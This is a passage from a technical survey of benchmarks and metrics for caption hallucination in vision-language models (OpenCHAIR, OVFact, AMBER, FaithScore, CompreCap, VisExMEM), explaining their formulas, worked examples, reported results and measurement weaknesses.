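*ODE* (2025), which introduces another benchmark built on generated images, compares generated images with photographs more directly. It tested MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP on COCO photographs, recent photographs from the internet and its own generated images, using tasks where the model chooses an answer instead of writing a description. Both models did slightly worse on the generated images than on the internet photographs. They did best on COCO, which *ODE* attributes to COCO images likely being in their training data.

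This is a point in favour of generated pictures, because a researcher can make new ones that no existing model has trained on. But a small difference on two models doesn't settle the matter for captions, and *ODE* used different images from OpenCHAIR. OpenCHAIR favours captions with rare objects by design, and some of its scenes are very odd, such as a dog in a wig. A model that has learned which things usually appear together may make more mistakes on these scenes than on the photographs its users are likely to take.

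In the human check, people judged 11.6% of the objects that models named in OpenCHAIR's pictures to be absent, compared with 2.6% of the listed objects named in COCO photographs. Models may hallucinate unlisted objects more often, or they may struggle with strange pictures, especially since all four had received further training on COCO captions. These figures can't separate the two explanations. OpenCHAIR is therefore better suited to testing whether a method helps with unusual objects than to estimating how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use.

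### A use from 2026

Zhong and colleagues used OpenCHAIR to test AdaIAT, a method for LLaVA-1.5 and similar models. They had noticed that LLaVA-1.5 attends more strongly to the text it has already generated when it names a real object than when it invents one. AdaIAT strengthens that attention when it falls too low. IAT, a simpler version, strengthens it all the time. The rival methods PAI and HGAI strengthen attention to the image instead.

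| Method | CHAIR_i on COCO | OpenCHAIR rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unmodified LLaVA-1.5 | 13.3% | 29.2% |
| PAI | 7.8% | 26.6% |
| HGAI | 6.9% | 26.1% |
| IAT | 9.0% | 25.4% |
| AdaIAT | 8.3% | 25.2% |

Unlike TLC-A, all four methods improve both metrics. This makes sense because they can affect any word the model writes, though Zhong and colleagues set AdaIAT's thresholds using COCO's labels. But the improvements are much smaller on OpenCHAIR. AdaIAT lowered CHAIR_i by 38% and the OpenCHAIR rate by only 14%. False alarms explain part of the difference, since they remain even when a method removes real hallucinations. If 11% of correct mentions were false alarms here too, AdaIAT would have removed about 22% of the real hallucinations, still well short of 38%.

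The choice of metric also changes which method looks best. HGAI and PAI have the lowest CHAIR_i, while AdaIAT and IAT have the lowest OpenCHAIR rates. The four OpenCHAIR rates are within 1.4 points of each other, so their order may not be reliable.

Zhong and colleagues have the judge sort objects into real, hallucinated and uncertain, and they leave the uncertain ones out of the formula, much as the original program drops "unsure" answers. This is fairer than counting every doubtful object as an error, but it makes the score depend on how readily the judge labels objects uncertain. The judge reads the caption but never sees the picture, so it cannot tell whether a lamp the caption doesn't mention is real or invented. It might label every such lamp uncertain, and the program would then drop the invented lamps along with the real ones.

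## OVFact: checking each object with detection tools

OVFact checks the picture itself, whereas OpenCHAIR's judge reads only a caption. Wysoczańska and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Warsaw University of Technology, released it in July 2025. A language model lists the objects that a description names, and two image-recognition tools search the picture for each one. OVFact needs no human-written reference, so it is practical for long descriptions, which are expensive to write by hand. Captions in DOCCI, a set of photographs that people described in detail, average 642 characters, compared with 52 for COCO's human captions.

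### From description to detections

The language model is Gemma 2 27B. Its instructions, much like those in ALOHA, are to list every visible object with its adjectives and leave out anything that can't be seen. The last rule should cover a sentence like "There is no dog in the picture", which CHAIR's word matching gets wrong. *OVFact*'s tests don't show whether it does, because they measure how many objects Gemma lists, not how many it should have left out. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) points out that caption metrics typically label a mention by whether the object is present, even if the caption doesn't assert that it is.

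The program then passes each phrase to OWLv2, an open-vocabulary object detector. Unlike DETR, the detector in ALOHa, it accepts any short phrase. OWLv2 draws boxes around the parts of the picture that fit the phrase and gives each box a confidence score. If a score is above the threshold, the object counts as present.

Detectors tend to miss things like sky, water and concrete, which long descriptions often mention, so the program also passes each phrase to OpenSeg, a segmentation model that matches phrases to areas of pixels instead of boxes. An object counts as present if either tool finds it.

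### The three formulas

If C is the set of objects that the description names and G is the set of those that the tools find, then:

OVFact_Prec = |G| / |C|

Recall needs a second set, R, of objects that the picture contains. Where detailed human captions exist, the program can extract R from them. Otherwise it searches the picture for each of 2,792 concepts and keeps those that the tools find. As in ALOHa, the program compares names by cosine similarity, and S_ij is the similarity between object i in the description and object j in R. Recall is the average similarity between each object in R and its closest match in the description:

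OVFact_Rec = (1 / |R|) × sum over j in R of (max over i in C of S_ij)

The final score is their F1:

OVFact_F1 = 2 × OVFact_Prec × OVFact_Rec / (OVFact_Prec + OVFact_Rec)

Several objects in R can share the same closest match, so the program never has to force unrelated objects into pairs, as ALOHa does.

In the example of the boy and his guitar, the output names six objects. Suppose the tools find the boy, the couch and the dog, but no cat or lamp. Precision is then 4/6 (67%) if the detector accepts "red guitar" for the brown guitar in the picture, and 3/6 (50%) if it rejects the phrase.

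For recall, suppose R contains the boy, the couch, the guitar, the dog and the rug, with the same invented similarities as in the ALOHa example. The boy, the couch and the dog have exact matches. The guitar scores 0.70 against "red guitar", and the rug scores 0.45 against "couch", its closest match. Recall is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.70 + 0.45) / 5 = 0.83. F1 is then 0.74 if the detector accepts "red guitar" and 0.62 if it doesn't.

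The table compares this output with two shorter ones, assuming that the detector accepts the phrase.

| Caption | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The full output | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| The same without the cat and the lamp | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| "A boy plays a red guitar." | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

The second and third captions have the same precision, so a model scored on precision alone would lose nothing by leaving out the couch and the dog. Recall penalizes those omissions. But F1, like THRONE's score, ranks the full output, which invents two objects, above a short caption that invents none, so it is useful to check precision separately.

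The recall formula is also generous, giving the output almost half credit for a rug it never mentions. The formula includes every object the output names, even those the tools could not find, so a caption that called the dog a cat would still get 0.65 for the dog. Naming another invented object lowers precision but cannot lower recall.

### How many real objects the tools find

Wysoczańska and colleagues tested each step on 100 images from DOCCI and 100 from Localized Narratives, another set of photographs with long human descriptions. They marked the objects in the human captions by hand and measured the share of these objects that each step recovered, which they call "specificity". The word usually means the share of absent things that a test correctly rejects.

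| Step | DOCCI | Localized Narratives |
|---|---:|---:|
| Listing objects with Gemma 2 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Listing objects with CHAIR's word matching | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Listing objects with word matching and a part-of-speech tagger | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Finding objects with both tools | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Finding objects with the detector only | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Finding objects with the segmentation model only | 0.46 | 0.67 |

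The second row shows that CHAIR can check very little outside the dataset it was built for. On DOCCI, it would leave unchecked 98% of the objects that people chose to mention.

The tools failed to find 28% of the objects named in the DOCCI captions, which gave the captions a precision of 0.72. People wrote these captions while looking at the photographs, so nearly all the objects should be there. An accurate model description of a DOCCI photograph would therefore also have a precision of roughly 72%, as if the model had invented more than a quarter of the objects it named. Because the tools miss so many real objects, OVFact's precision is not an estimate of the share of named objects that are real.

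The misses affect some descriptions more than others. Wysoczańska and colleagues report that the tools are less reliable on distant, very fine-grained or heavily hidden objects, and they attribute the lower result on DOCCI to its more detailed captions. A model that correctly mentions a distant kite therefore risks lower precision than a model that mentions only the boy and the dog. Recall doesn't make up for this when there are no human captions. If the tools can't find the kite, it won't be in R either, so mentioning it lowers precision and adds almost nothing to recall.

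### Accepting objects that are not there

All the objects in this test came from human captions, so the test doesn't measure how often the tools accept an invented object. A checker that accepted every phrase would have scored a perfect 1.00. Accepting invented objects is the more important error for a hallucination metric, and how often it happens depends heavily on the detector's threshold. With a low threshold, the detector accepts more small and half-hidden objects, but also more invented ones. The paper doesn't give the threshold's value, although the code is public.

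Both kinds of error affect the score. Let h be the share of named objects that the model invented, s the share of real objects that the tools accept, and f the share of invented objects that they accept. The expected precision is:

s × (1 − h) + f × h

If s = 0.72 and we assume f = 0.20, a model that invents 10% of its objects would score about 67%, and one that invents 30% would score about 56%. The real difference of 20 points shrinks to about 10. The ranking is still correct as long as s and f are the same for both models, but they may differ if one model writes about harder objects than the other.

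Results from another test suggest that OWLv2 is poor at rejecting absent objects. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) introduced an open-vocabulary model that finds and outlines objects, and they measured how well it and other models could tell whether a named thing was in a picture. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers no better than guessing. On one part of their benchmark, OWLv2 scored between 0.23 and 0.32 and SAM 3 scored 0.76. On another part, which three people had annotated independently, SAM 3 scored 0.82 and people scored 0.94.

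The benchmark includes absent phrases chosen to be confusing, which makes it harder than asking about random objects. It is also more relevant here, because models tend to invent plausible things. The results don't carry over exactly, since they cover OWLv2 without OpenSeg, at a threshold that Carion and colleagues set.

Part of the weakness comes from how developers train detectors. When Carion and colleagues trained a version of SAM 3 without misleading phrases for things absent from the image, it scored only 0.44 on this measure, compared with 0.68 when they included 30 such phrases per image. They also gave the model a separate component that determines whether the named thing is in the image before other parts locate it. Adding language models they had trained to check the results raised the full model's score from 0.82 to 0.87.

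OVFact's parts can be replaced, and SAM 3 looks like a better choice of detector than OWLv2. But a new detector would change every score, so results from before and after the switch would not be comparable.

### Attributes and relations

Because Gemma keeps the adjectives, the detector receives "red guitar" rather than just "guitar". In principle, this lets OVFact catch attribute hallucinations, and the paper's illustration shows it flagging a "red blanket" and "white curtains". How reliably it does so depends on whether the detector uses the adjective.

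Bianchi, Carrara and colleagues (2023) tested this for several open-vocabulary detectors, including OWLv2, in *The devil is in the fine-grained details*. For each object, they gave the detector one correct description and five wrong ones. They measured mean average precision, a standard detection score out of 100 that depends on both placing the box and choosing the right description. The larger version of OWLv2 scored 63.2 when the wrong descriptions belonged to other objects, but 25.4 when they differed from the correct one in a single attribute, such as "dark brown" for "light grey". The second score is slightly below its predecessor's, although OWLv2 was trained on billions of web images.

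Colour was the easiest attribute. With two wrong descriptions per object, the same version scored 53.3 on colour, 36.9 on material, 23.3 on pattern and 12.2 on transparency. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that text accompanying images on the web mentions colours more often than patterns or transparency.

OVFact's check is more lenient than theirs, because the detector scores "red guitar" without comparing it with other colours. A brown guitar may be enough to put the phrase above the threshold, even if "brown guitar" would have scored higher. Giving the detector several colours and checking which one scores best would be a stricter test. When the detector rejects "red guitar", a developer can't tell whether the guitar is missing or only the wrong colour.

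OVFact doesn't check relations. It doesn't pass the words "beside him" to the tools, so the score would be the same if the output correctly put the dog across the room. The detector draws boxes around the boy and the dog, and a program could use them to estimate the distance, but OVFact uses only the confidence scores. Wysoczańska and colleagues limit their metric to objects and leave relations to future work.

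### A list of 2,792 concepts

OVFact's recall score uses a fixed list of 2,792 concepts, taken from the categories of four labelled datasets (Visual Genome, LVIS, Open Images and Objects365). The list is about 35 times as long as COCO's, and it does less harm than CHAIR's because it affects only which omissions count. If a model invents an object that isn't on the list, the detection tools still check for it and precision falls.

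The list can be long without adding much computing time, because the detector processes the picture and the phrases separately. The program can therefore prepare the phrases once and reuse them for every picture. Going from one phrase to 2,792 raised the detector's time per image from 7.35 to 7.58 milliseconds, and 300,000 phrases raised it to 12.93. These figures don't include the time Gemma takes to read every description.

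False detections are a stronger reason for caution. Nearly all of the 2,792 concepts are absent from any given picture. If the tools wrongly accepted 1% of them, R would contain about 28 objects that aren't in the picture, which could easily outnumber the real ones. With 300,000 concepts, the same error rate would add about 3,000. Recall would then penalise a model for leaving out these absent objects and reward it for mentioning them.

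### Agreement with people

Wysoczańska and colleagues compared OVFact and ALOHa with people's judgements of precision, using descriptions of DOCCI photographs. The annotators also chose the more descriptive of each pair of descriptions, which tests recall. The study included a third metric, CLIP-Image-Score, which uses an image generator to make a picture from the description and compares it with the original photograph.

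| Metric | Agreement on precision | Agreement on descriptiveness |
|---|---:|---:|
| ALOHa | 48.6% | – |
| CLIP-Image-Score | 52.7% | 55.4% |
| OVFact | 72.1% | 80.7% |

OVFact is clearly the best of the three. Its figure of 72.1% comes from only about 72 comparisons of precision, so its margin of error is about 10 points either way, but it is still well above chance.

Agreement also varied a lot between pairs of models. It was 90.9% for InstructBLIP against PaLI-5B, which had been further trained on DOCCI, but only 53.8% for GPT-4V against PaLI-5B and 50.0% for GPT-4V against InstructBLIP. The two low figures may be due to chance, since they come from only about 25 comparisons in total and agreement was 88.9% for GPT-4V against LLaVA-1.5. They may also reflect the penalty for mentioning things that are hard to detect, if GPT-4V mentions more of them. That would be a serious problem for testing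 current models, and a larger study could show whether it is happening.

### Choosing training data

A reference-free metric can score captions that no person has checked, including the machine-written ones that developers use to train new models. Wysoczańska and colleagues used OVFact's F1 to score every description in ShareGPT4V, a set of about 100,000 descriptions by GPT-4V, some of which contain hallucinations. They trained PaliGemma 2, an open vision-language model, on the highest-scoring descriptions, using the 3-billion-parameter version in their main experiments. They tested the trained models on DOCCI and Localized Narratives.

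Training on the 40% of descriptions with the highest OVFact scores raised precision on DOCCI by 3 points over training on all of them, with almost no loss of recall. Selecting by OVFact also beat random selection at every training set size tested, and its advantage was largest for the smallest sets. Selecting by ALOHa, or by how predictable each description was to the untrained model, did no better than random selection. Selecting by OVFact's precision alone lowered recall as the training set shrank, because precision alone again favors descriptions that say less.

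Choosing data with OVFact and then measuring the results with OVFact is circular. A model trained on descriptions that OWLv2 can verify may learn to mention objects that OWLv2 detects well. Two other results make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Models trained on the selected data also had better CHAIR scores on COCO, with similar or higher recall, and CHAIR doesn't use OWLv2. In 68.2% of comparisons, people also preferred the descriptions of a model trained on the best 20% of the data to those of a model trained on all of it. The annotators did not compare it with a model trained on a random 20%, so it is unclear how much of the preference is due to OVFact's selection and how much to the smaller training set.

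### Grounding as a training task

Ji and colleagues had recommended grounding as a way to reduce hallucination, and some developers now train models to locate objects as well as describe them. The idea is that a model will stop inventing objects if it has to point to each one. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, found that grounding reduced hallucination little or not at all.

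They trained otherwise identical models with and without two grounding tasks: matching a description to a box in the image, and writing captions that give box coordinates for each object. They then scored long descriptions of Objects365 photographs with a version of CHAIR that matches names by similarity. With both tasks added, CHAIR_i fell from 30.8% to 26.4% for a model based on Llama-3, rose from 27.2% to 27.7% for one based on Phi-3, and stayed at about 26.1% for one based on Vicuna. A second Vicuna model, with a different interface between image and text, got worse, from 31.5% to 35.1%.

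Asking the trained models to write boxes into their short captions lowered CHAIR_i on Objects365 by at most 2.4 points, and the captions named fewer of the objects in the picture. One model invented a woman in a painting and drew a box for her. A box from the model that wrote the caption is therefore poor evidence that the object is there. OVFact instead gets its boxes from a separate detector that is not given the rest of the description. Geigle and colleagues trained each model for two to four days on a single graphics card, and acknowledge that grounding might help at a larger scale.

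### Grounding-based checks in 2026

*Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) uses a simpler metric of the same kind. The paper studies how to alter a picture so that a model overlooks an object in it, which can lead the model to hallucinate another object in its place. A parser picks out the objects that the model names only after the alteration, and GLIP, another open-vocabulary detector, looks for them in the altered picture. The hallucination rate is the share of objects named in the new caption that GLIP cannot find. This is close to one minus OVFact's precision. It has no recall term, so it again favours short captions. It also ignores any object that the model had already hallucinated before the alteration.

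*Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) trains a small verifier for each model to spot unsupported objects while the model generates text. The verifier learns from object mentions labelled by CHAIR, so its training data still depends on CHAIR's fixed object list. For a test on nocaps photographs, the paper uses human-verified labels and leaves out any object whose presence is unknown, which is fairer than treating unlabelled objects as absent.

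*CLOSE* uses no detector. For each object in a caption, it shows the model only the picture and asks whether the object is there. On LLaVA-1.5's long descriptions, CHAIR_s fell by 42% when this check rejected 20% of the objects and by 93% when it rejected 50%. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, rejecting 35% cut hallucinations from 313 to 14, excluding words that CHAIR's script had miscounted. Rejecting that many objects must also remove some real ones.

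*ReflectCAP* (2026), which introduces a method for writing detailed captions, also combines precision and recall in an F1 score but doesn't rely on detectors. To measure precision, it splits a caption into atomic claims and checks each against both the picture and a human reference. For recall, a model answers prepared questions about the picture using only the caption. The claims and questions can cover colours and positions as well as objects, but someone has to prepare the references and questions for every picture, which OVFact doesn't require.

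## FaithScore and AMBER: checking attributes and relations

OVFact can reject the lamp in the invented output about the boy and his guitar, but it cannot detect that the dog is on the wrong side of the room. Such errors seem common. *ChainMPQ* (2025), which introduces a method for reducing them, cites research in which nearly 40% of vision-language models' hallucinations concerned relations between objects.

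A list of attributes and relations would have to be enormous. Adding 50 attributes and 50 relations to COCO's 80 categories would give 4,000 combinations of an object with an attribute and 320,000 combinations of two objects with a relation. Labelling each photograph would also take far longer. Ten objects form 90 ordered pairs, and several relations can hold for the same pair. The order matters because "a boy chasing a dog" and "a dog chasing a boy" describe different scenes.

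Gaps in the labels would also be harder to interpret. CHAIR's rule that an unrecorded object is absent is usually right, because COCO's annotators looked for every listed object. The rule fails for properties, because an annotator who labels a guitar "brown" has not denied that it is wooden, old or shiny. To mark "red" as wrong without also penalising "wooden", a program needs information about which properties exclude each other.

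Many attributes and relations are also matters of degree or viewpoint. There is no fixed height at which a building becomes tall, and no fixed distance at which a dog stops being beside someone. "To the left of the boy" can mean the viewer's left or the boy's.

Two projects from November 2023 get around these problems in different ways. AMBER keeps human labels but tests only a few attributes and relations that annotators can settle. FaithScore replaces the labels with a vision-language model that checks each claim against the picture.

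### AMBER: free text for objects only

In *AMBER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 1,004 images from COCO's 2014 test set, which has no public labels, and from Unsplash, a site with free photographs. They chose clear pictures and discarded any that were too hard to annotate fully. For each picture, annotators recorded:

- every visible object, including background ones such as the floor;
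- attributes of those objects, namely their state (such as colour or shape), number and actions, each with a correct and an incorrect value;
- whether two objects are in direct contact;
- absent objects that a model is likely to imagine in such a scene.

The tester then prompts a model with "Describe this image." A program picks out the nouns in the description and keeps those on a list of all the objects annotated anywhere in the dataset. If R is the set of objects it keeps, A the objects annotated in the picture, and H the absent objects that a model is likely to imagine, the four free-text scores are:

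CHAIR = 1 − |R ∩ A| / |R|

Cover = |R ∩ A| / |A|

Hal = 1 if CHAIR is above 0, otherwise 0

Cog = |R ∩ H| / |R|

CHAIR corresponds to the original CHAIR_i, and Cover is object recall. Hal records whether a description contains any invented object. Cog is the share of named objects that annotators expected models to invent. The published figures are averages over all descriptions.

Suppose the annotators recorded the boy, the couch, the guitar, the dog and the rug in the invented photograph, and listed a cat as a likely invention. Suppose also that "lamp" is on the overall list because another picture contains one. The output names six listed objects, so its CHAIR is 2/6, its Cover 4/5, its Hal 1 and its Cog 1/6. These scores would be the same if the output had given the right colour for the guitar or the right place for the dog.

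The free-text half of AMBER is still a closed-vocabulary metric, with 337 kinds of object instead of 80. It adds recall to CHAIR but has the same problems with word matching. Wang and colleagues note that the program can count the "water" in "water bottle" as an object.

| Model | CHAIR | Cover | Hal | Cog |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4V | 4.6% | 67.1% | 30.7% | 2.6% |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5% | 49.4% | 23.6% | 1.9% |
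| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8% | 51.0% | 36.4% | 4.2% |

GPT-4V has a lower CHAIR than Qwen-VL but a higher Hal, probably because it covers many more of the objects in each picture and so has more chances to make an error.

### AMBER's yes/no questions

AMBER tests attributes and relations only with yes/no questions because, Wang and colleagues explain, a model writing freely may not describe the annotated ones. It has 7,628 questions about attributes, such as whether the dog is running, and 1,664 about relations. Another 4,924 are about absent objects, much like POPE's questions.

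Every relation question has the same form: "Is there direct contact between the {object 1} and {object 2} in this image?" Contact is a sensible choice because annotators can usually see whether two things touch, but it is only a small part of what people mean by a relation. For the boy and the dog, a model could correctly answer "no" and still write that the dog is beside him, or that he is feeding it.

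AMBER's F1 also needs careful reading, because it treats "no" as the positive answer and the published scores imply that "no" is correct for about two-thirds of the questions. A model that always answered "no" would have a precision of about 66% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of about 80%. Only three of the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested did better. To guard against this, they also report accuracy, which would be only about 66% for a model that always answered "no". But their overall AMBER Score combines CHAIR with F1, so it rewards a bias towards "no".

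Wang and colleagues conclude that models are most prone to hallucinate about relations, but their results are more mixed. Five of the nine models, including GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5, were more accurate on relations than on attributes. GPT-4V, for example, got 84.0% of the relation questions right and 80.4% of the attribute questions. The reason may be that questions about contact are easier than questions about other relations.

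### FaithScore: from sentences to claims

*FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces a metric for free-form answers as well as captions. Because these answers often mix description with explanation or opinion, the program first splits the text at punctuation marks and has ChatGPT label each piece as descriptive or analytical. It then checks only the descriptive pieces against the picture, so it would check "a dog sleeps on a rug" but skip "dogs make good companions."

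ChatGPT then breaks the descriptive pieces into atomic claims of five types: objects, relations, colours, counts and everything else. Finally, a vision-language model looks at the picture and decides whether it supports each claim. If there are n claims, s_i is 1 when the model accepts claim i and 0 when it doesn't, and w_i is the claim's weight, then:

FaithScore = (sum over i of w_i × s_i) / n

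Jing and colleagues set every weight to 1, so the score is the share of claims that the verifier accepts. They also define a sentence-level version, the share of descriptive pieces without a false claim.

This approach needs no list of attributes or relations, because it takes the claims from the model's output. If a model writes that a dog is running, the verifier only has to check whether the dog is running.

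The output about the boy says, "A boy on a couch plays a red guitar. A dog sleeps beside him, near a cat and a lamp." A careful reader could split it into 13 claims:

| Type | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | boy, couch, guitar, dog | cat, lamp |
| Properties | the dog is sleeping | the guitar is red |
| Relations | the boy is on the couch; the boy plays the guitar | the dog is beside the boy; the dog is near a cat; the dog is near a lamp |

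Seven of the 13 claims are true, so with a perfect verifier the score is 54%. FaithScore is the first metric discussed so far to count all four mistakes in this output. The sentence-level score is 0 because every piece contains at least one mistake.

### One mistake, several false claims

The cat accounts for two of the six false claims, because the claim that the dog is near it is also false. The lamp accounts for two more. Deleting the cat raises the score to 7/11 (64%), whereas correcting the guitar's colour raises it only to 8/13 (62%). An invented object that the text relates to three other things would add four false claims.

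One could argue that an invented object should cost more than a wrong colour, since it misleads the reader more. But here the penalty depends on how many relations the sentence happens to include, not on how serious the error is. It also depends on how the language model splits the text:

| Claims extracted from the same output | True claims | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Properties and relations only | 3/7 | 43% |
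| All 13 claims | 7/13 | 54% |
| All, with "near a cat and a lamp" as one claim | 7/12 | 58% |
| Objects and properties only | 5/8 | 63% |

All of these ways of splitting the text are plausible. The first treats the boy's existence as part of the claim that he is on the couch, and the last leaves out relations, as most object metrics do. The score changes by 20 points even though the output and the verdicts stay the same. As with ALOHa, scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same language model and prompt.

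A simple remedy is to check relations only between objects that are present. That would drop the claims that the dog is near the cat and near the lamp. Each invented object would then count once, and the score would be 7/11. FaithScore instead treats the claims as independent, so the verifier can even reject the claim that there is a lamp and accept that the dog is near it.

The choice of which sentences to check also affects the score. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to write better captions, uses a prompt that extracts every assertion, including subjective ones. It then tests whether a person could point to what each assertion describes in the image. Phrases such as "adds depth" and "inviting the viewer" fail this test. FaithScore would probably label them analytical and skip them. Skipping them is better for measuring hallucination, because vague praise doesn't mislead anyone about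 what is in the picture. But a factual claim goes unchecked if FaithScore mistakes it for an opinion.

FaithScore also doesn't penalise omissions. An answer that says only "A boy is on a couch" would score 100% if that were true of the image. Jing and colleagues recommend reporting the average answer length alongside the score, but length is a crude substitute for recall, since a long answer can still cover little of the image.

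### How well FaithScore agrees with people

Jing and colleagues compared FaithScore with human judgements of about 180 answers by LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Annotators identified the descriptive pieces of each answer, corrected the list of claims that ChatGPT had extracted from them, and marked each claim as supported or hallucinated. Each answer received a grade from 1 to 5 according to its share of hallucinated claims. An answer with none gets 5, one with less than a third gets 4, and one with only false claims gets 1. The answer about the boy would get 3, because 6 of its 13 claims are false.

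The table shows how strongly each metric's scores correlated with these grades. A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is none.

| Metric | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FaithScore | 0.482 | 0.384 | 0.476 |
| SPICE | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.254 |
| CLIPScore | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.117 |
| CHAIR | 0.168 | 0.192 | 0.148 |
| BLEU-4 | −0.019 | −0.082 | −0.058 |

FaithScore is clearly the best of these, but its Pearson correlation of 0.482 means it accounts for only about 23% of the variation in the human grades. Kendall's measure is normally lower than Spearman's on the same data, but for FaithScore it is much higher, so one of the two figures may be wrong.

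The comparison also favours FaithScore, because the human grades use the same method as the metric. The annotators started from ChatGPT's claims, and the grade depends on the share of false ones. CHAIR was compared with grades that included colours and positions, which it was not designed to check. Asking people to rate the answers without showing them any claims would have been a fairer test.

Jing and colleagues also tested the steps separately. ChatGPT correctly classified 90.7% of 1,382 pieces of text as descriptive or analytical. LLaVA-1.5 was the most accurate verifier, judging 85.1% of 1,380 claims correctly, compared with 67.2% for the original LLaVA.

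An accuracy of 85.1% is less impressive if most of the claims are true. On a larger set of questions, FaithScore accepted 84% of LLaVA's claims and 81% of InstructBLIP's. If the human labels had similar proportions, a verifier that accepted every claim would be right more than 80% of the time. Balanced accuracy would show whether LLaVA-1.5 is much better than such a verifier at catching false claims, but Jing and colleagues report only ordinary accuracy. They also don't report it separately for objects, colours and relations, so it is unclear how far to trust the verifier on relations.

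Using LLaVA-1.5 as the verifier also means that it checks its own answers when it is one of the models being tested. When Jing and colleagues ranked six models with FaithScore, LLaVA-1.5 came first on every kind of question. It may well be the best of the six, but Chen, Yang and colleagues found that it often confirms objects it has hallucinated. A verifier from a different family of models would be less likely to repeat the mistakes of the model being tested.

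The ranking also depends on whether one counts claims or pieces. mPLUG-Owl was fourth of the six by its share of accepted claims (71.7%) but second by its share of pieces without an error (72.9%). Its errors may be concentrated in a few pieces, each with many false claims. The first ranking is more informative for a user who wants to know how much of a text to believe, and the second for an editor who has to rewrite every faulty sentence.

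### Scoring against a scene graph

A scene graph records a picture as objects, their attributes, and the relations between them. For attributes and relations, it is the closest equivalent of an object list, but annotators have to make a new graph for each picture.

In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models via Directed Scene Graph for Comprehensive Image Captioning*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2024) made such graphs by hand for 560 COCO images. Their benchmark, CompreCap, covers 412 kinds of object. Annotators outlined the objects, described each one's attributes, and recorded important relations as a subject, a verb or position, and an object. The graph is "directed" because it distinguishes a girl looking at a teddy bear from a teddy bear looking at a girl.

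The graph also ties each attribute to its object. An earlier benchmark, DetailCaps, matches objects, attributes and relations separately, so a caption that swapped the colours of the boy's hair and the guitar would lose no points.

To score a caption, a program matches its nouns to the annotated objects by word similarity. It then gathers the sentences that mention each matched object and has Llama-3 rate from 0 to 5 how well they express the annotated attributes. It does the same for relations, using sentences that mention both objects. After converting each average to a scale from 0 to 100, the program combines them:

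S = 0.25 × objects + 0.35 × attributes + 0.40 × relations

In CompreCap, Lu and colleagues gave relations the greatest weight because relations are the hardest to describe. *SC-Captioner* (2025), which trains models to correct their own captions, weights objects, attributes and relations 5, 5 and 2, so relations count for only 17% of its score. It reports that its metric agrees better than BLEU-4, METEOR and CAPTURE (the metric from DetailCaps) with four people's rankings of captions for 100 images. Both weightings are defensible, but a method that mostly fixes relations would look much better on CompreCap than on SC-Captioner's metric.

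CompreCap's score agrees closely with human ratings, with a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Kendall correlation of 0.927. But these figures come from only 11 data points, the average scores for ten models and a set of human captions. They are good evidence that CompreCap ranks models well but little evidence that it can judge a single caption, because averages are much easier to predict. BLEU-4 reached a Pearson correlation of 0.867 in this comparison, although its correlation with the grades of individual answers was about zero in the FaithScore experiment.

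CompreCap measures how much of the graph a caption covers, not how much of the caption is true. In the example, the cat and the lamp wouldn't lower the score because they aren't in the graph. Calling the brown guitar "red" should get a low rating, but so would leaving out its colour. A low score can therefore mean hallucination, omission or both.

The human captions in the benchmark scored highest, but only 63.0 out of 100, with an attribute rating of 2.78 out of 5. The rating is low because people don't mention every property the annotators recorded, not because they get almost half of them wrong. GPT-4o came close at 60.1, while MiniGPT4-v2 scored 42.3 despite writing captions more than twice as long as the human ones.

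The experiment is a good argument for splitting up the comparison. When Lu and colleagues gave Llama-3 a written version of the graph and asked for a single score, it rated the human captions below most of the models' captions. The Kendall correlation between its scores and human ratings was only 0.309.

A scene graph can also be used to count errors. *PLANE* (2026), which introduces a method for reducing hallucination, breaks outputs into triplets such as "dog, beside, boy". A language model checks each triplet against a detailed caption and a scene graph to decide whether it is a hallucination. The cat and the lamp would count against the output. But the judge reads only the caption and the graph, so, like OpenCHAIR's judge, it has difficulty with true details that nobody wrote down.

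### VisExMEM: claims with evidence

The most recent metrics keep FaithScore's basic method but use better verifiers. *VisExMEM* (Roy, Leiter and Eger, 2026) trained two versions of Qwen3.5, an open vision-language model, to split a text into claims and check them. Claims can concern objects, attributes, actions, relations, counts or negation. Because negation is a separate type, a correct statement that something is absent can count as true.

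For each claim, an object detector called GroundingDINO first marks the relevant regions of the picture. The model then looks at these regions together with the full picture and gives a log-probability to "yes" and to "no". If m_i is the first minus the second for claim i, and there are M claims, then:

q_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−m_i))

VisExMEM = (1 / M) × sum over i of q_i

A claim scores 0.5 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so a doubtful claim lowers the overall score less than one for which "no" is much more likely. The program writes its explanation only after fixing the scores, so a persuasive explanation cannot change them.

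Training includes pairs of claims that differ in one detail, such as "two dogs" and "three dogs". In the last stage, the developers also reward the model if hiding the marked region of the picture lowers its confidence more than hiding a random region does. This should make the model less likely to accept the claim "a red guitar" just because red guitars are common.

Roy and colleagues compared their metric with human judgements on AGITA-Bench, a new set of 600 images with accompanying texts that contain 8,735 claims. Half of the images are photographs with captions, and half are AI-generated pictures with the prompts used to generate them. People rated each claim from 0 to 4 and each whole text from 1 to 5. The figures below are Spearman correlations with those ratings, averaged over three levels of difficulty.

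| Evaluator | Whole text | Single claims |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, claim by claim | 0.667 | 0.647 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, whole text at once | 0.624 | – |
| VisExMEM, 9 billion parameters | 0.547 | 0.449 |
| Qwen3.5 without the training, claim by claim | 0.466 | 0.365 |
| VQAScore | 0.431 | 0.420 |
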